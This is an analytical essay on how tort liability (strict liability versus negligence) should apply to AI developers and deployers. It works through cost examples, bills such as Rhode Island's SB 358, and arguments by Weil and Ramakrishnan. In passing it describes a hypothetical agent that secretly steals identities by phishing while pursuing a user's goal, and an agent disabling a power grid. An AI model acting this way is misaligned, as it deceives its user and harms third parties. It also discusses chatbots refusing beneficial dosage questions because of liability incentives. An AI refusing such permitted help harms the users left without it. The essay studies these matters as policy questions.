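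Checking matters less when the AI is more accurate. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of operation would harm the patient. If *ρ* is 0.8, about 45 of every 1,000 operations that the AI recommends would be harmful. If *ρ* is 0.98, only about four would be. Checking can then prevent very little harm, so it makes more sense to hold the developer liable.

In the model, improving the AI or the experts who check it can also backfire. Experts may stop checking a somewhat better AI while checking is still worthwhile, and the developer may invest too little in accuracy when experts become better at catching errors.

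In this model, a human always takes the final action, so under the proposed rule the AI would only enable the harm. Yet the best choice of defendant changes as the AI improves, which is a reason to doubt that liability should depend on who performs the last step. The model leaves out a lot, however, including agents that act without an expert.

### What negligence might miss

The ordering-tool example assumes that a court knows about the developer's safeguard. But Weil expects courts to consider only a narrow range of precautions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It generally doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a smaller car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all,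 given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require. Suppose the developer and the deployer have both taken reasonable care, leaving an expected loss of $2 million. A $500,000 research project would let the developer halve that loss. Under a negligence rule, the developer owes nothing, so it gains nothing from the project. If it were strictly liable, it would save $1 million in expected damages and come out $500,000 ahead.

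The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also argues for strict liability in a one-page case for its model bill. It says victims can't prove carelessness when only a few labs have access to the evidence about design and training.

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence law covers more than Weil suggests. Selling a product at all can be negligent, as with a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball, a British judge similarly said that people shouldn't play on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. A developer that claimed nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would have to explain why it released the model anyway, and might face punitive damages. This is a good answer to Weil's point about the decision to release a system, but it hardly addresses precautions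 that nobody has discovered yet, because a jury can rarely blame a company for not using them.

Ramakrishnan writes that Weil also worries about causation. If a developer carelessly skipped a round of testing, the victim must show that the testing would have prevented her injury, which may be hard when nobody understands why the model acted as it did. But courts often relax the rules of proof when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that a jury can infer that carelessness caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely.

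### Benefits the developer doesn't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, as in the example of the careless university. The same problem affects which questions a model will answer.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common painkiller. In a year, the answers earn the developer $1 million and bring $20 million in benefits to free users and others who don't pay for them. They also lead to $3 million in harm, mostly because some users use accurate answers to harm themselves. The benefits far exceed the harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million on the answers, so it would train the chatbot to refuse such questions. Under a negligence rule, it could keep answering them as long as it took reasonable care.

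Weil thinks that people exaggerate how much liability would discourage innovation. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it causes. Society charges steelmakers for pollution even though steel is useful. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil has also proposed subsidising the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders.

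A general subsidy would not solve the painkiller problem. If the government gave the developer $10 million, the developer could keep the money and still save $2 million by refusing to answer the questions. The government would have to subsidise the painkiller answers specifically, and do the same for countless other uses. Ramakrishnan also points to vaccines, where liability probably drove some useful products from the US market until Congress intervened.

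One compromise is to apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave most harm under negligence law. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line clearly. The danger rises by degrees from a model that finds flaws in simple code, to one that finds flaws in complex code, to one that can attack a power grid by itself. As such models spread, releasing one could also help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for that benefit.

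Rhode Island's SB 358, a bill that Weil helped to design, would make a developer liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities through phishing emails. The victims could sue the developer without having to identify a precaution it should have taken.

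The bill keeps much of the proposed rule's appeal in cases where an AI system performs the harmful step. It avoids most of the rule's problems with enabling, because the maker of the translation model would not be liable for a fraudster's intentions. A careful developer would still have to pay for its agent's wrongs, but it could keep giving people useful information.

Other scholars also want different rules for different cases. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that some AI harms belong under negligence and others under strict liability, product liability or new legislation. Logue would replace lawsuits over certain uses of AI with a federal compensation scheme like workers' compensation, which pays set benefits without proof of fault.

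### Defendants that can't pay

If a deployer has no money, making the developer pay at least gives somebody a reason to prevent the harm. In a 2005 economic model by Hay and Spier, which De Chiara and colleagues summarise, it is best to make only users liable if they can pay for the harm they do and can see how much manufacturers invest in safety. If users can't pay in full, it may be worth making manufacturers cover only the shortfall.

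In the ordering-tool example, this would lead the developer to add its safeguard, which would reduce the total from $10 million to $6 million. It would also give the developer a reason to insist that deployers carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, and a shortfall rule would make that much less profitable when those companies can't pay. But a company's ability to pay isn't enough to justify holding it liable. If it were, the victim could also sue the company that supplies the pharmacy's electricity.

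The worst accidents could bankrupt the developer too. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets, a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns add each programme's cost to the expected loss, first for society and then for the developer, which can lose at most its $5 billion.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for a strictly liable developer |
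|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives developers a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer can avoid liability and survive.

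That is true, but the incentive may be too weak. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will choose it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If the court would demand the comprehensive programme, the developer will spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only if courts demand less than the ideal level of care.

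Liability can make a company more reckless once it faces a ruinous judgment. With little left to lose, it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan expects this under any form of liability, though less under negligence, because the company might still win its case.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes combining strict liability with wider use of punitive damages. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes the aim as letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Suppose an agent disables a regional power grid for ten minutes and causes $1 million in damage, but could easily have caused a blackout lasting weeks. A court could make the developer pay for the risk of the longer blackout as well as for the actual damage, while the company can still afford it.

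The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe, and courts would have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that never happened. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* expresses doubt that liability alone does much to reduce catastrophic risks, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs. Ramakrishnan also concludes that governments need to regulate the most advanced AI before it causes harm.

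### Stopping one step short

If the law is stricter on performing the harmful step than on enabling it, companies can also respond by redesigning their products to leave that step to a person. In a pharmacy, this makes patients safer if the technician checks each dose before approving the order. If she approves 200 orders a day without reading them, at five seconds each, the pharmacy loses about 17 minutes of her time a day without making patients any safer.

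Negligence law has this problem too, but to a lesser extent. The developer might persuade a jury to put some of the blame on the technician, which it couldn't do if the agent acted alone. But the jury could also find the developer careless for relying on a click that nobody would take seriously, so the redesign is a much less dependable way to avoid liability.

If the law treated performing and enabling alike, developers would no longer benefit from leaving the final click to the user. They would then have a reason to make their systems stop helping much earlier, for example by refusing to discuss doses at all. They will try to keep that help just below whatever amount counts as enabling.

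### Testing less

A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour may produce the evidence a victim needs to prove causation. The results can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will therefore discourage developers from investigating risks when society depends heavily on them to do so.

Negligence shares this problem. Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse than strict liability in that test results can help a victim prove carelessness, but better in that a thorough testing record can help the developer win. Under strict liability, that record is no defence, and evidence of causation is more damaging to the developer because the victim needs to prove little else.

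However, strict liability also gives developers a reason to test more. If an injury is easy to trace to the model, as when an agent submits a fatal order from a known account, the developer will have to pay whether or not it tested, so it would rather find the fault first. The incentive to avoid testing is greatest for harm that only the developer's own research would reveal, such as a chatbot gradually worsening some users' delusions.

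Negligence lawsuits can also reveal a company's internal decisions, because plaintiffs have to show what the company did wrong. The Raines, for example, allege in their complaint that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to launch a model a day before Google's. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to look for such evidence, though they might still want it to support a claim for punitive damages.

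Legislators could discourage developers from remaining ignorant of harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm or don't hire independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, which is one reason he wants regulators to directly require testing.

Developers may also hesitate to set ambitious safety goals if a court could use those goals against them. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, describes how this could happen in product liability. Developers typically program safety measures with goals such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended and can count as a malfunction, however good the system is. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a "perfection tax". Ramakrishnan's plan to let juries infer carelessness from a malfunction is less vulnerable to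 this problem because the developer can still show that it took reasonable care.

### Publishing the weights

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs can help victims prove that the model was involved in an attack. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can run the model privately and leave no such record. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring victims to prove causation can therefore reward developers for releasing models in the riskier way.

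Suppose a developer expects misuse of its model to cause $10 million in damage if it keeps the weights private and $20 million if it publishes them. If the weights stay private, victims could use the developer's logs to prove that the model was involved in 80% of the damage. If the weights are published, victims would not have those logs and could prove it for only 10%. Under the sufficient-ground version of the proposed rule, the developer would expect to pay $8 million if it kept the weights private and $2 million if it published them, so publishing would save it $6 million while doubling the damage.

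A negligence rule would reverse the incentive if a court considered the private release reasonable and the publication careless. The developer would then owe nothing for keeping the weights private and $2 million for publishing them. That might still not deter a developer that expected to earn $5 million from publication. Courts could increase the amount owed by accepting weaker proof of causation from victims of a careless release, as they have sometimes done in other negligence cases.
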